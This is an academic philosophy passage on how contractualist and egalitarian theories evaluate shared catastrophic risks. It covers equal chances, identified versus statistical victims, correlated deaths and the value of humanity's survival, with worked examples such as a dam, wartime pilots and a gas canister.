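The loss of a whole community is harder to express as an individual's complaint. Suppose a flood drowns everyone in a valley where people speak their own language. Someone who grew up there and moved away can object that she has lost the place she came from and most of the people she could speak to in that language. But many people would regret the language's disappearance even if no such emigrant existed. Their regret is about the impersonal value of the language itself, so a contractualist who thinks this loss matters has to count it separately from individual complaints, as Frick does with total harm.

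Grief gives people a more personal reason to care whether they face a risk together or separately, but it can favour a shared fate. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, knowing that one is defective but not which one. If they take four different planes, one will die and three will mourn. If they fly together, they have a three in four chance of all surviving and a one in four chance of all dying. Each person's risk is one in four either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the prospect of bereavement. A mother could reasonably complain about a rule that made the family travel separately, because she would risk losing her husband or a child as well as her own life.

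Both grief and the collapse of institutions harm people who outlive the disaster. If it killed everyone, no one would be left to suffer either. Yet some writers assign an especially high cost to human extinction. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*, Richard Posner estimated the cost of extinction in 2100 at $336 quadrillion, by valuing each of twelve billion lives at $28 million. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the US Environmental Protection Agency was using a value of about $8 million per life, and Posner chose a high value to reflect the horror of extinction. Unless a person loses more by dying with everyone else than by dying alone, the additional $20 million per life does not measure any loss she could complain of.

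## Does an equal chance of death make a shared catastrophe fair?

A person may care whether others had a better chance of survival than she did, even if dying along with everyone else is no worse for her than dying alone. In the Rotterdam experiment, participants disagreed about whether two groups should share a fate, but most wanted both groups to have the same chance. A risk that kills either everyone or no one gives people equal chances and equal results, so it might seem the fairest way to endanger them.

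### Diamond's coin

Much of the interest in equal chances goes back to the economist Peter Diamond's short 1967 comment on Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose we can either give a prize to Ann or toss a fair coin to decide whether she or Ben gets it. Either way, the total benefit is the same and one person gets nothing. On Harsanyi's assumptions, if it is equally good for Ann or Ben to have the prize, every lottery between them is equally good too, even one that gives Ann a 99 per cent chance. Diamond thought tossing the coin was better than simply giving Ann the prize, because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

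One defence of Harsanyi, which Fleurbaey gives, is that Ann's winning the prize in a fair toss is a different outcome from her being given it without one. If the toss makes things better, he says, the figures 4 and 0 omit something relevant. *Fairness and risk attitudes* agrees that we need to distinguish outcomes carefully, but points out that this doesn't tell us how to describe them, or whether any description captures Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

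The missing information has to include the past. Once Ann has won the toss, Ben has already had his chance of the prize. Someone who looked only at his present chance, which is zero, would want to keep tossing.

### Broome on equal claims

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, which Piller sets out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains why the coin is fair but only second best. In this theory, a person has a claim to a good if the reason for giving it to them is a duty owed to them, as when a patient has a claim to treatment. Fairness requires us to treat equal claims equally. If everyone with an equal claim gets the same amount, the outcome is perfectly fair, even if they get "none at all".

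Suppose a doctor has one indivisible dose and two equally ill patients. Giving the dose to neither is perfectly fair. A lottery is less fair, because only one patient will get the dose, but it treats their claims equally in one respect, by giving them the same chance. Choosing one patient outright doesn't even do that. Still, the doctor shouldn't throw the dose away. Broome holds that claims also ought to be satisfied, which is a separate requirement from fairness, and here the benefit of treating somebody outweighs the loss of fairness.

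Broome calls the chance a surrogate for satisfying the claim. He thinks we may weigh this surrogate against whatever fairness we could achieve in the outcome. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, objects that equal chances should count only after we have made the outcome as fair as we can.

### Preventing favouritism or sharing out chances

One could accept Diamond's verdict and still deny that a chance is worth anything to the person who loses. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve describe two views of lotteries, using terms from Wasserman's *Let them Eat Chances* (1996). On the prophylactic view, a lottery is fair because it prevents favouritism. On the distributive view, an equal chance is itself a fair share of something with expected value.

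Wasserman opens with the American draft lotteries of 1940 and 1970, which critics challenged because the lots seemed poorly mixed. The dates drawn fell into clusters that thorough mixing would have made extremely unlikely. If nobody intended this or could have predicted who would benefit, there is little to object to on the prophylactic view, since no official favoured anyone. On the distributive view, the accident could still be unfair, because some young men may have had a worse chance than others.

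According to Lazenby, Wasserman thinks lotteries can express people's equal status but do not make a distribution fairer. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, also denies that equalising people's prospects is valuable in itself.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't choose between the two views but show how to fit the distributive view into their theory. Suppose Teresa can either toss a coin to decide whether Adam or Bill has full sight, or simply give it to Adam. Either way, one boy ends up at 1 and the other at 0.65. If lotteries only prevent favouritism, and everyone knows that Teresa is impartial, she should be indifferent. If a chance is a fair share, it belongs in her description of the outcomes, because a boy who ends up at 0.65 after an even chance of full sight has suffered less unfairness than one who never had a chance. This is true whichever way the coin lands, so by the Principle of Full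 Information she should toss it.

The boy who loses the toss gains no well-being from having had a chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that the chance loses its value to him once the toss goes against him. But the fact that he had it still affects how fairly Teresa treated him.

Teresa must still compare the coin toss with the first medicine, which leaves both boys at 0.8. On the more concave of the two scales used earlier, the toss was worth about 0.788, so she should toss the coin if giving the boys equal chances makes the outcome better by more than about 0.012.

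Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, try to include equality of chances and equality of outcomes in one formula. They compare three arrangements for two people. In the first, a coin toss leaves both at 1 or both at 0. In the second, a coin toss decides who gets 1 and who gets 0. In the third, the person who gets 1 is fixed in advance. Diamond prefers the second to the third because it gives the two people equal chances. Broome prefers the first to the second because it also gives them equal outcomes.

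One of their formulas multiplies the equally distributed equivalent by a factor that equals one when people have the same expected share and is smaller otherwise. With square roots throughout, the two tosses keep their earlier scores of 0.5 and 0.25, while the fixed choice falls from 0.25 to about 0.243. In this version, choosing the winner in advance lowers the score far less than letting one person do badly while the other does well.

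### Equality without scarcity

In all these examples, there is not enough of some good for everyone with a claim to it. Hersch and Rowe, in *Lotteries, Queues, and Bottlenecks*, treat chances as a secondary good, which we can distribute fairly when we cannot give everyone the good itself. A patient who loses the draw for the single dose could get it only by taking it from someone with an equally strong claim.

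Suppose a company plans an experiment that has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone on Earth. It can truthfully tell anyone who objects that it has favoured nobody and that its own staff face the same risk. That answers a complaint of unfair treatment. But the objector can also say that she would have been safe without the experiment, and that nobody else would have had to die to keep her safe.

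To answer her complaint about the danger, the company has to point to something she can expect to gain, or to what somebody else would lose if the experiment didn't go ahead. It can't answer her by appealing to equal treatment. Broome's theory shows why: a universal catastrophe is perfectly fair in his sense because it leaves everyone's claim to life equally unsatisfied, whether its probability is one in a million, one in a hundred or one.

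Even the reply to the complaint of unfairness depends on conditions that a real disaster may not meet. If the profits from the experiment go to shareholders, people share the danger equally but not the gain. If some people would survive, as they might in an AI catastrophe, the outcomes are unequal too. Piller also points out that a claim's strength depends on what the claim is to. If people have a claim to a reasonably long life, a woman of seventy has already had most of what she is owed and a girl of ten has not, so killing them both does not treat their claims equally.

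### Places for half, or an even chance for all

Survival can be scarce when the danger already exists and we can't be sure of saving everyone. Suppose a dam is about to burst above a town of 1,000 people who can't leave in time. The engineers can finish a shelter for 500 people, who will be chosen by lot, and the rest will drown. Or they can try to repair the dam, with a 50% chance of saving everyone. If the repair fails, all 1,000 people will drown.

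| | Shelter filled by lot | Attempted repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Expected deaths | 500 | 500 |
| Chance that everyone dies | 0 | 1/2 |
| Chance that someone dies | 1 | 1/2 |
| Expected equally distributed equivalent (square root) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected square of deaths | 250,000 | 500,000 |

An ex ante contractualist initially has no reason to prefer either plan. If a life counts as 10, each resident's expected well-being is 5 under both, so nobody can complain about which one the engineers chose.

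The plans may still differ in whether they can be justified to everyone, because the shelter has a second stage. After the draw, somebody has to shut the door on 500 people, and Frick's Decomposition Test requires that this be justifiable to each of them. Suppose there is still time to attempt the repair instead. Switching would raise the expected well-being of a resident without a place from 0 to 5 and lower that of a resident with a place from 10 to 5. If the strength of a complaint depends only on the size of the loss, the two residents have equal complaints, and the town may shut the door. If it also depends on how bad a person's prospects are in absolute terms, the excluded resident has the stronger complaint and the shelter fails the test.

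Grief could also break the tie, as it did for Schelling's family. If losing half of her neighbours lowers each survivor's well-being by 1, the shelter gives each resident an expected well-being of 4.5, so everyone has better prospects with the repair.

Ex post egalitarians prefer the repair even when grief is set aside, because the shelter is certain to leave half the town far worse off than the other half. Choosing who gets in by lottery is fairer than letting the mayor choose friends, but it doesn't make the outcome equal.

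With the square root, a repair with only a 26 per cent chance of success beats the shelter, since it scores 0.26. Yet choosing the repair raises expected deaths from 500 to 740 and nearly halves each resident's chance of survival. Every resident would choose the shelter for herself. This is a lot to give up to avoid inequality, and an egalitarian who won't accept it needs a less concave function.

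A catastrophe-averse planner chooses the shelter, because avoiding the second 500 deaths matters more to her than avoiding the first 500. Keeney's conflict between catastrophe aversion and risk equity doesn't arise, because the lot gives everyone the same risk. But no resident can object beforehand that the repair makes her own death more likely, so the planner has to justify her choice by the total harm or the value of the town's survival.

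### Rapoport's pilots

The shelter and the repair give everyone the same risk. In a case from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, which Steuwer retells, sending some people to certain death would make everyone safer before the selection. At an Allied air base in the South Pacific during the Second World War, a pilot had a one in four chance of surviving his missions. Planes could carry more bombs if they carried less fuel, but then they could not return. Under an alternative policy, half the pilots would fly one-way missions and die, and the other half would not fly at all. A lottery to decide who flew would reduce each pilot's risk of death from 75 to 50 per cent and the expected deaths per hundred pilots from 75 to 50.

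According to the story, which Rapoport could not vouch for, the base still rejected the policy. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that people object to dooming anyone to certain death. A pilot who died under the ordinary rule was unlucky, but his commanders had given him a real chance of coming back.

Steuwer builds on this a general distinction between luckless and doomed victims. He starts from Broome's remark that someone who misses out on a scarce good has more to complain about if she never had a chance of getting it, and he applies the same idea to harms. Suppose a vaccine kills a small number of people. If it kills them through a random mutation, they are luckless, because each could have escaped. If it kills only people with a certain gene, they were doomed as soon as they received the vaccine, even though nobody knew who they were. This is why his objective ex ante contractualism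 discounts the complaints of luckless victims but not those of doomed ones.

To test whether the pilots' policy repels us only because the losers would know that they were going to die, Steuwer imagines that every pilot boards a plane and that neither the pilots nor their commanders know which planes carry bombs. Anyone who finds his plane empty at the first target flies to another base. Every pilot now takes off believing that he has an even chance of survival, and Steuwer finds the policy just as objectionable. He argues that a contractualist who goes by what people know would have to approve of it because it lowers each pilot's risk, and that an ex post contractualist would have to approve of it because it saves lives. Only the objective version condemns it.

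Nir Eyal's rival explanation is that the commanders themselves would be killing the pilots, whereas under the ordinary rule the enemy kills them. Steuwer replies with a case in which sabotage has left some planes short of fuel and the commanders could still call all the planes back. He thinks that by letting the mission continue, the commanders would doom some pilots without killing them.

If the lot is random, each pilot's objective risk before the draw is also only 50 per cent, so Steuwer needs the Decomposition Test to reject the policy. He says the policy fails the test when the doomed pilots have to take off. But if the ordinary rule were restored at that point, a doomed pilot would gain only a one in four chance of survival, worth 2.5, whereas a spared pilot would lose a three in four chance, worth 7.5. If complaints depend on what people stand to lose, the spared pilots have the stronger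 ones. Steuwer can reach his verdict only by giving great priority to whoever has the worst prospects, or by treating certain death as objectionable for some reason beyond the size of the loss. Rejecting the policy would also mean an average of 25 more deaths for every hundred pilots.

### If the result is already settled

The distinction between luckless and doomed victims seems to disappear if determinism is true. The laws of physics may fix how a coin will land before anyone tosses it, and if they do, everyone who loses a lottery was bound to lose.

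In *Determinism and the Value and Fairness of Equal Chances*, Otsuka (2017) argues that the true chance of a lottery outcome, such as a fair coin landing heads, is almost certainly either zero or one, and that the figure of one half reflects our ignorance. He still thinks that such a lottery makes it fairer to give a life-saving resource to one of several people with equal claims. Given their evidence, it is rational for them to value their chances equally, so the lottery gives them equal amounts of something they have reason to want. In a later talk, *Equal chances versus equal outcomes*, Otsuka (2024) explains that a chance is valuable mainly because it may deliver the good, and that it need not improve anyone's life in itself.

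He admits it is somewhat paradoxical that ignorance of who will live and who will die makes things fairer. But he doesn't think we should create ignorance to make things fairer. If the engineers already had a reliable list of who would win the draw for the shelter, burning it would not make the draw fairer, because the rational value of a chance depends on the best available evidence, and we can't assess that value by destroying evidence.

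Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, requires more of a lottery. It should be possible to tell the losers truthfully that the result "could easily have gone the other way" and that they could have won. This excludes many lotteries in which the chances reflect only ignorance. In Steuwer's example, the person with the earliest birthday in the year wins the lottery. Suppose the town fills its shelter this way and nobody knows anyone's birthday in advance. All the residents have equal chances as far as they know, which may be enough for Otsuka. Spiekermann would object that a resident born on 31 December could not easily have won.

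Steuwer also denies that determinism in physics would turn every coin toss into a lottery like this one. He argues that objective chances depend on the level at which we describe the world. A full description of every particle might settle how a coin will land, but we make choices at the level of people, coins and actions, and a description at that level leaves the outcome open. Nobody can choose the exact force of a flip, for example. So a coin has an objective chance of one half of landing heads before the toss, but once it has landed under somebody's hand, the probability of one half expresses only our ignorance.

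In the dam case, this dispute matters much more for the shelter than for the repair. If the result of the draw is already determined, 500 particular residents are doomed and the other 500 are safe, so their chances are equal only relative to what people know. If the result of the repair is already determined, either all 1,000 are doomed or all are safe. Their chances are equal on any interpretation of probability, so the repair treats them equally without needing randomness. But if the repair fails, the engineers can't justify a resident's death by saying that her place went to somebody with an equal claim. They can justify the attempt to her only by the chance of survival it gave her and the lack of a better option.

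## Are the victims of a universal catastrophe identified or statistical?

Before the engineers try to repair the dam, they could name all 1,000 people who will drown if the repair fails, but they don't know whether anyone will drown. In most decisions about public safety, the reverse is true. A road safety agency can be practically certain that people will die in accidents next year, but it can't name any of them. Economists and philosophers call these people statistical victims, as opposed to identified victims, whom we already know to be in danger.

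Thomas Schelling introduced the distinction between identified and statistical victims in 1968. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) quotes his best-known example. Schelling says that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, many people will mail small donations. But if Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die, hardly anyone will donate.

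The effect does not depend on details like the girl's age and hair. Żuradzki describes experiments by Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in which people gave more if the recipient had already been chosen, even though they knew they would never learn anything else about the recipient. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, also accepts a minimal form of identification. In one of his examples, a man lies injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner, and we need not know his name.

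In *Identified Person “Bias” as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, Stefánsson quotes a definition of the preference as a greater inclination to help people "identified as those at high risk of great harm". This definition requires that we can pick the people out and that their risk is high. The two usually go together, because finding out who will be harmed turns one person's small risk into a near certainty. But a universal catastrophe would harm everyone, so we can pick out its victims in advance even if each person's risk is low.

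### Who will die, and whether anyone will

We can write the risk to Charlotte Williams, the resident of Santa Barbara, as a product:

her risk = chance that anyone dies × chance that she dies if anyone does

The first factor reflects uncertainty about whether there will be any deaths, and the second reflects uncertainty about whose they will be.

| | Chance that anyone dies | Charlotte's chance of death if anyone dies | Her risk |
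|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 1 in 40 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Guns | 0.63 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 40 million |
| Gas | 1 in 40 million | 1 | 1 in 40 million |

Independent risks with a larger expected death toll resemble Wheel. In Gas, all the uncertainty is about whether anyone will die. The government could name every potential victim by printing the state's population register, but none of them is at high risk, so the definition Stefánsson quotes does not count them as identified victims. They don't fit Schelling's hospital example either, because there we expect additional deaths and only don't know who will die.

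Discussions of identified lives often treat the two kinds of uncertainty as one. Żuradzki, for example, compares a case in which exactly one person will die with a vaccine that carries independent risks for a million children, and assumes that the difference between dependent and independent probabilities doesn't matter morally. This simplification is reasonable for his examples, because someone is certain to die in the first and practically certain to die in the second, but it would not be reasonable if the children would either all live or all die.

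Ex ante contractualists discount Charlotte's complaint by both factors, whereas Otsuka, who rejects any preference for identified victims, discounts it only by the first. In Gas the two discounts are equal, because the second factor is one. But under Otsuka's other principle, that we should prevent the greatest expected harm, the expected death of one Californian outweighs Bob Johnson's leg. So his two principles agree about Wheel but conflict when the victims will either all die or all survive.

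Frick charges that ex post contractualists confuse knowing that someone will die with knowing who will die. This charge has no force in Gas, because we know neither. We do know that Charlotte will die if anyone does. On Frick's view, this is not enough to give her an undiscounted complaint, even if we can easily find her name and address.

### Reasons to favour the person in danger now

Suppose we can treat either one woman, who will otherwise die, or four others, exactly one of whom will otherwise die. According to Żuradzki, Daniels thinks we have an additional reason to save the first woman because her risk is concentrated. She is certain to die without treatment, whereas each of the others has a 75 per cent chance of surviving without it. If the second group contained a hundred women with a 1 per cent risk each, the reason would be stronger.

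Correlation doesn't affect this reason. If there were instead a one in four chance that all four women would die together, each would still have a 75 per cent chance of surviving, and the expected number of deaths among them would still be one.

Stefánsson defends a similar priority by suggesting that a gain in someone's chance of survival usually matters more the lower that chance was to begin with. In his version of the trapped miner case, the money for a rescue could instead reduce the risk of death for each of a hundred other miners by one percentage point, so we expect to save about one life either way.

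Suppose the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Rescuing the trapped miner raises his chance from 0 to 1, a gain of 1. Raising another miner's chance from 0.90 to 0.91 is a gain of about 0.0053, so the safety work is worth 0.53 in total for 100 miners. We should rescue the trapped miner unless the safety work would protect at least 191 others. It makes no difference whether the others would die in separate accidents or in a single collapse, because the calculation uses only each miner's own chance.

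The same formula applies to a risk shared by everyone. Suppose we could either rescue the miner or remove a one-in-a-million risk that all eight billion people on Earth will die. The expected number of deaths from that risk is 8,000. Removing it would raise each person's chance of survival by a millionth, which is a gain of half a millionth on the square-root scale. These gains total 4,000, so removing the risk is worth as much as rescuing 4,000 trapped miners. A strict ex ante contractualist, who compares complaints one at a time, would still rescue the one miner, because the miner's complaint is 10 and each other person's is 0.00001.

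The square root may even undervalue the removal of the shared risk. Stefánsson allows that extra chances of survival could start to matter more again when a person is already almost certain to survive. If we leave other dangers aside, everyone who faces a one in a million catastrophe is in that position.

*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* reports a related psychological explanation of the preference. Karen Jenni and George Loewenstein propose that people care more about saving lives when the victims make up a large share of the group at risk. An identified victim is a group of one, so the whole group will die without help. The article also mentions studies in which people worried more about a vaccine if only a tenth of the population was susceptible to its side effects, although about a thousand people would die either way.

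This makes no obvious prediction about a universal catastrophe. If the catastrophe happens, it will kill 100 per cent of the group, the same proportion as for the trapped miner. But the expected proportion is only one in a million. The vaccine studies held the number of deaths roughly constant, so they can't show which of these proportions people respond to. Even a clear answer would explain the preference without showing that it is justified.

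Hare (2012), in *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, offers a different defence, based on what would have happened if we had chosen otherwise. As Żuradzki explains it, a person is merely statistical if there is no fact about who would have died. It is not enough that we can't find out. Suppose pure chance will determine which of the four women dies. If we treat them, we raise each one's chance of survival from 75 to 100 per cent, but there will never be a fact about whose life we saved. We will have done something quite good for four people, whereas treating the first woman does something very good for one. Hare thinks that, other things being equal, we should concentrate good effects and spread out bad ones.

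His rules are hard to apply if the four women share a fate. Treating them is still only quite good for each, so the first rule seems to favour the other woman. But if we leave them untreated, either all four will die or none will, so other things are no longer equal. If we treat them, there will not even be a fact about whether we saved anyone.

Żuradzki doubts that Hare's distinction has much practical importance. Hare holds that we have a stronger obligation to two merely statistical people than to one identified person, so his rules mainly matter when the numbers are equal. Żuradzki also argues that Daniels's concern with distributing chances can favour unidentified people. Suppose five men will die unless we act, and we can save either one particular man or one of the other four, without knowing in advance which. The second option gives four men a 25 per cent chance each, which is more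 equal than giving one man certain survival and the rest no chance.

Steuwer reaches a similar verdict in a case adapted from Hare. You can go north and save one person, or go south, where an indeterministic coin toss will determine which of two people you save. He argues that the two southerners' complaints about losing a 50 per cent chance of survival are serious enough to add together, and that their complaint about unequal chances then makes the case for going south the stronger one.

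Steuwer's argument would also apply if the coin decided whether you saved both southerners or neither. Each would still have an even chance, and the person in the north would still have none. You would then have to pass up a certain rescue for a journey that might save nobody. Someone who finds this harder to accept than his verdict must think that we have a special reason to make sure we save at least one person. None of the three people could invoke that reason on his own behalf.

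### Deaths that nobody can predict

Few writers distinguish between kinds of statistical lives. Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones*, distinguish them by whether we can predict the number of deaths. Statistical lives are predictable if we can estimate fairly accurately how many will be lost, and unpredictable if most likely no one will die but there is a small chance that many will. Lipsitch et al. argue that society often protects unpredictable lives less, even when the expected number of deaths is the same.

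Suppose a chemical plant has 100,000 neighbours. Its fumes give each of them an independent one-in-10,000 risk of death every year. Its storage tank has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of exploding and killing them all. The expected toll from each hazard is ten deaths a year.

According to a summary by the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt was a research fellow, the neglect arises partly because common ways of estimating low probabilities tend to underestimate them. If the plant has operated for fifty years without an explosion, its owners may treat the risk as zero. Records help even less with a universal catastrophe, because anyone who consults them will find that none has happened, whatever the true probability was.

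Lipsitch and his colleagues also point to rational incentives to treat small risks as though they were smaller, and limited liability could create such an incentive here. Suppose the company owes $5 million for each death and has $500 million. The fumes will cost it about $50 million a year. An explosion would cost it no more than the $500 million it has, so the expected cost of the tank is only $50,000 a year. The company has a thousand times as much financial reason to deal with the fumes as with the tank, although the two are equally dangerous to the neighbours. If a catastrophe killed everyone, there would also be nobody left to sue the company.

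Lipsitch and his colleagues argue that there is no ethical reason for the difference in care. An ex ante contractualist can agree, since each neighbour has the same risk from both sources. Ex Post Discounting conflicts with their claim. The fumes are almost certain to kill somebody, so the worst-off neighbour's complaint against them is very close to 10, whereas her complaint against the tank is 0.001. An ex post contractualist who accepts these figures would have a moral argument for much the same neglect that Lipsitch and his colleagues regard as a market failure. (Francis, who also wants to protect people from unlikely disasters, objects to the ex ante view as well, because he thinks it gives identified people too much priority.)

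They add that deaths one decision-maker can't predict may be predictable for society as a whole. If there were 10,000 such tanks around the world, about one would explode in a typical year, and an international regulator could plan for it. This argument doesn't extend to a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because there is no larger population to average over. Several independent dangers together make such a catastrophe more likely, but it can still happen only once.

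### One person under two descriptions

Hare argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016) that we should do what is best in expectation for everyone. This argument, like Frick's Argument from the Single Person Case, assumes that each person has definite prospects. Anna Mahtani denies this, because a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person.

The problem comes from the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks could believe something about Hesperus, which they saw in the evening, without believing it of Phosphorus, which they saw in the morning, although both were Venus. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* applies the same idea to patients. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine and expects two patients, Alice and Belinda. She learns that Ms Smith has arrived and that Ms Jones will be late, but doesn't know which is Alice. A full dose gives a patient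 a well-being of 10, half a dose gives 4, and no dose gives 0.

If Penelope treats whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected well-being of 5, which is better than the 4 each would have if she split the dose. But the same two patients are also called Ms Smith, who is certain to get 10, and Ms Jones, who is certain to get 0, so splitting the dose is better for Ms Jones. The ex ante Pareto principle doesn't specify which pair of names to use.

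Now suppose Penelope also has an experimental treatment that she can give to both patients. It has a 50% chance of curing both completely, and otherwise it does nothing for either.

| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever came first | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shared experimental treatment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under both sets of names, the shared treatment is better than splitting the dose. The same would be true under any other set, because every description refers to somebody at 10 if the treatment works and somebody at 0 if it fails.

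Mahtani's examples show how unusual this is. If Penelope has dropped a coin under the sofa and can't see how it landed, she can invent a description that refers to one patient if the coin landed heads and to the other if it landed tails. Mahtani argues that we can't exclude such artificial descriptions without making a moral choice about which features of people matter. She considers two ways to repair the principle. The first counts an option as better for everyone if it is better under at least one suitable set of descriptions, but she argues that this turns the principle into a version of utilitarianism. She prefers the second, which requires the option to be better under every suitable set.

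Her stricter test could be a serious problem for Frick's argument about the riskier vaccine. If "whichever child does worst" is an acceptable description, and the doses for a million children work independently, that child has practically no chance of surviving and would be much better off with a paralysed leg. When all the doses come from one batch, that child has the same 99.9 per cent chance of survival as every other child, however we describe them. So the argument passes the stricter test only if the doses all work or all fail together.

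The result holds for the risk of death in any catastrophe that kills everyone or no one. It doesn't always hold for expected loss, since "the oldest person alive" has less life left to lose than "the youngest". It also fails when someone outside the group stands to gain, as Bob does in Gas, because some descriptions refer to people in no danger.

### A catastrophe that is already settled

Steuwer's objective ex ante contractualism gives complaints only to people whose identity is fixed when we act, and discounts those complaints by objective chance, so he needs a way to choose among descriptions of a victim. He illustrates the choice with three speeches that a president might make to the victim of a policy. The first is addressed to Charlotte Williams by name, the second to the Californian with the genetic predisposition, and the third to whoever turns out to die. Steuwer thinks the first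 two are equally good justifications because each is meant for one particular person, whereas the third isn't yet addressed to anyone when the president acts.

Steuwer disagrees with Frick, who treats victims as unidentified if finding them would be impossible or too burdensome. Żuradzki criticises this condition with the example of a vaccine that fails in everyone who has a certain rare gene. If a test for the gene were simple and free, Frick would count these people's complaints in full, but if it were very expensive, he would discount them. Steuwer argues that the price of a test shouldn't matter, because contractualism concerns what we could justify to people under ideal conditions.

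Finding the right description helps when we don't know who will die, but not when we don't know whether anyone will. Suppose that the gas in Gas comes from a sealed canister, that one canister in forty million is lethal, and that nobody can test this one. Its contents are already fixed, so the objective risk from its release is either 0 or 1 for Charlotte, and the same for every other Californian. In Dust, the government knew that the person with the predisposition would certainly die, even though it couldn't name her. With the canister, no description of a Californian reveals whether her risk is 0 or 1, because all Californians have the same risk. A large asteroid that may already be on a collision course would put the whole world in this position.

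Steuwer's examples don't include a case like this, so we can only infer what his view implies about it. One possible reply is that we should discount complaints for uncertainty about whether anyone is doomed, but not for uncertainty about who is doomed. Steuwer wants contractualism to guide choices, and when no description reveals the objective risk, we have only our evidence to go on.

On this reply, the strongest complaint depends both on the pattern of deaths and on whether the result is already settled. A risk is independent but settled if, for example, each Californian has a separate one in forty million chance of having been born with a gene that makes the government's plan fatal. There is a 63 per cent chance that at least one person has the gene. If someone does, "the first carrier in alphabetical order" refers to a person who is certain to die, so her complaint is 10, discounted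 only by the 63 per cent chance that she exists.

| Pattern of deaths | Result still open | Result already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one person dies | 0.00000025 | 10 |
| Independent risks | 0.00000025 | 6.3 |
| Everyone or no one dies | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |

The figures in the last column match those from Ex Post Discounting. If the inference is correct, correlation makes no difference under objective ex ante contractualism while the result is still open, but it does once the result is settled. The canister would then be far easier to justify than the dust, although each is expected to kill one person. Steuwer presents this kind of leniency as a problem for ex post contractualists, but he would have to accept it himself for settled risks.

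Steuwer could avoid it by adding up the complaints within each possible situation before discounting them, which would give the Californians a total of 10 against Bob's 2. But he rejects this outcome-by-outcome rule elsewhere. The rule would also make the canister about forty million times as hard to justify as the original gas, which the government may release on his view, even though nobody could detect a difference between the two risks.

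He also cannot refuse to discount complaints for uncertainty about whether anyone is doomed. If any possibility that everyone is already doomed gave each person a complaint of 10, a one in a trillion chance that the canister was lethal would count as much as certainty, and the government could hardly do anything.

If the canister could be tested, Steuwer would have a better answer, because there would be a fact for the government to discover. The government could then justify the release to Charlotte by saying that it had checked the canister first. For a sealed canister, the most defensible reply still seems to be to discount complaints for uncertainty about whether anyone is doomed. But this gives Charlotte the same complaint as she has on Frick's view, so the distinction between luckless and doomed victims makes no difference for people who are all doomed together.

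## Can dying together make a person's complaint stronger?

Every calculation so far has used the same value for L, the size of a person's loss from dying in the ex ante formula, whether she dies alone or with everybody else. If she would lose more by dying in a universal catastrophe, a shared risk would give her a stronger complaint than an independent risk of the same size, even on a strictly ex ante view.

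### The people who come after us

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that later became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what we value depends on other people living on after we die. He asks each of us to suppose that we will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after our death. A cancer researcher who knew this might well lose interest in her work. A cure could be decades away, and even if she found one tomorrow, people would benefit from it only for a short time. Scheffler thinks people might well lose interest in political reform, large building projects and having children too.

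One could explain this by saying that it is irrational to pursue a goal you know you can't reach. Scheffler replies that people readily work towards goals they don't expect to see achieved in their own lifetimes. The researcher's work would seem pointless to her if everyone else were going to die, even though the prospect of her own death doesn't make it seem so.

The asteroid would also kill the people we love, which would horrify us even if the rest of humanity survived. To exclude that horror, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for over twenty-five years. The last generation can live out normal lives, yet apathy spreads even to sex, and the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested. Scheffler finds the general picture plausible and concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to us that strangers will be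 born in the future than that we ourselves survive. He thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would probably lack confidence in their activities from the start, so he doesn't think disappointed expectations explain the apathy.

If the end of humanity matters more to us than our own deaths, a universal catastrophe might seem to more than double each person's loss. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the novel can't support the comparison. In its story the present generation will die and no future generation will replace it, so we can't tell from our horror at the combination which part is worse. Hiller considers this an empirical question and thinks philosophers should consult social scientists about it. The last generation might also do better than the novel suggests. Someone who gave up cancer research could look after ageing friends or play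 in an orchestra, and have as good a life as before, while still regretting that nobody would come after her.

Scheffler's examples also rely on people knowing what is coming. The researcher loses heart because she lives on after hearing about the asteroid. If a catastrophe killed everyone without warning, she would die still confident in her work. She would still have lost something if events a person never experiences can make her life go worse. Scheffler argues that such events can matter to us. But people care about many things that don't affect how well their own lives go, and contractualists can't treat all of these concerns as complaints.

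### Whose loss is extinction?

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considers, from a contractualist perspective, four reasons for thinking extinction wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and involve psychological trauma. She argues that contractualists may count only the last two. Endörfer, following Scanlon, says that personal reasons must be tied to a person's well-being, claims or status. The loss of civilisation may be terrible, but it need not be tied to any one person in this way.

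Scheffler's argument involves both personal and impersonal losses. He holds that humanity's survival matters to us in its own right and that many other things in our lives would matter less without it. A researcher who has spent thirty years on a cure could use the second point to object that her life's work will come to nothing. But if she only thinks it would be a great pity for humanity to end, she is describing an impersonal loss, however strongly she feels about it.

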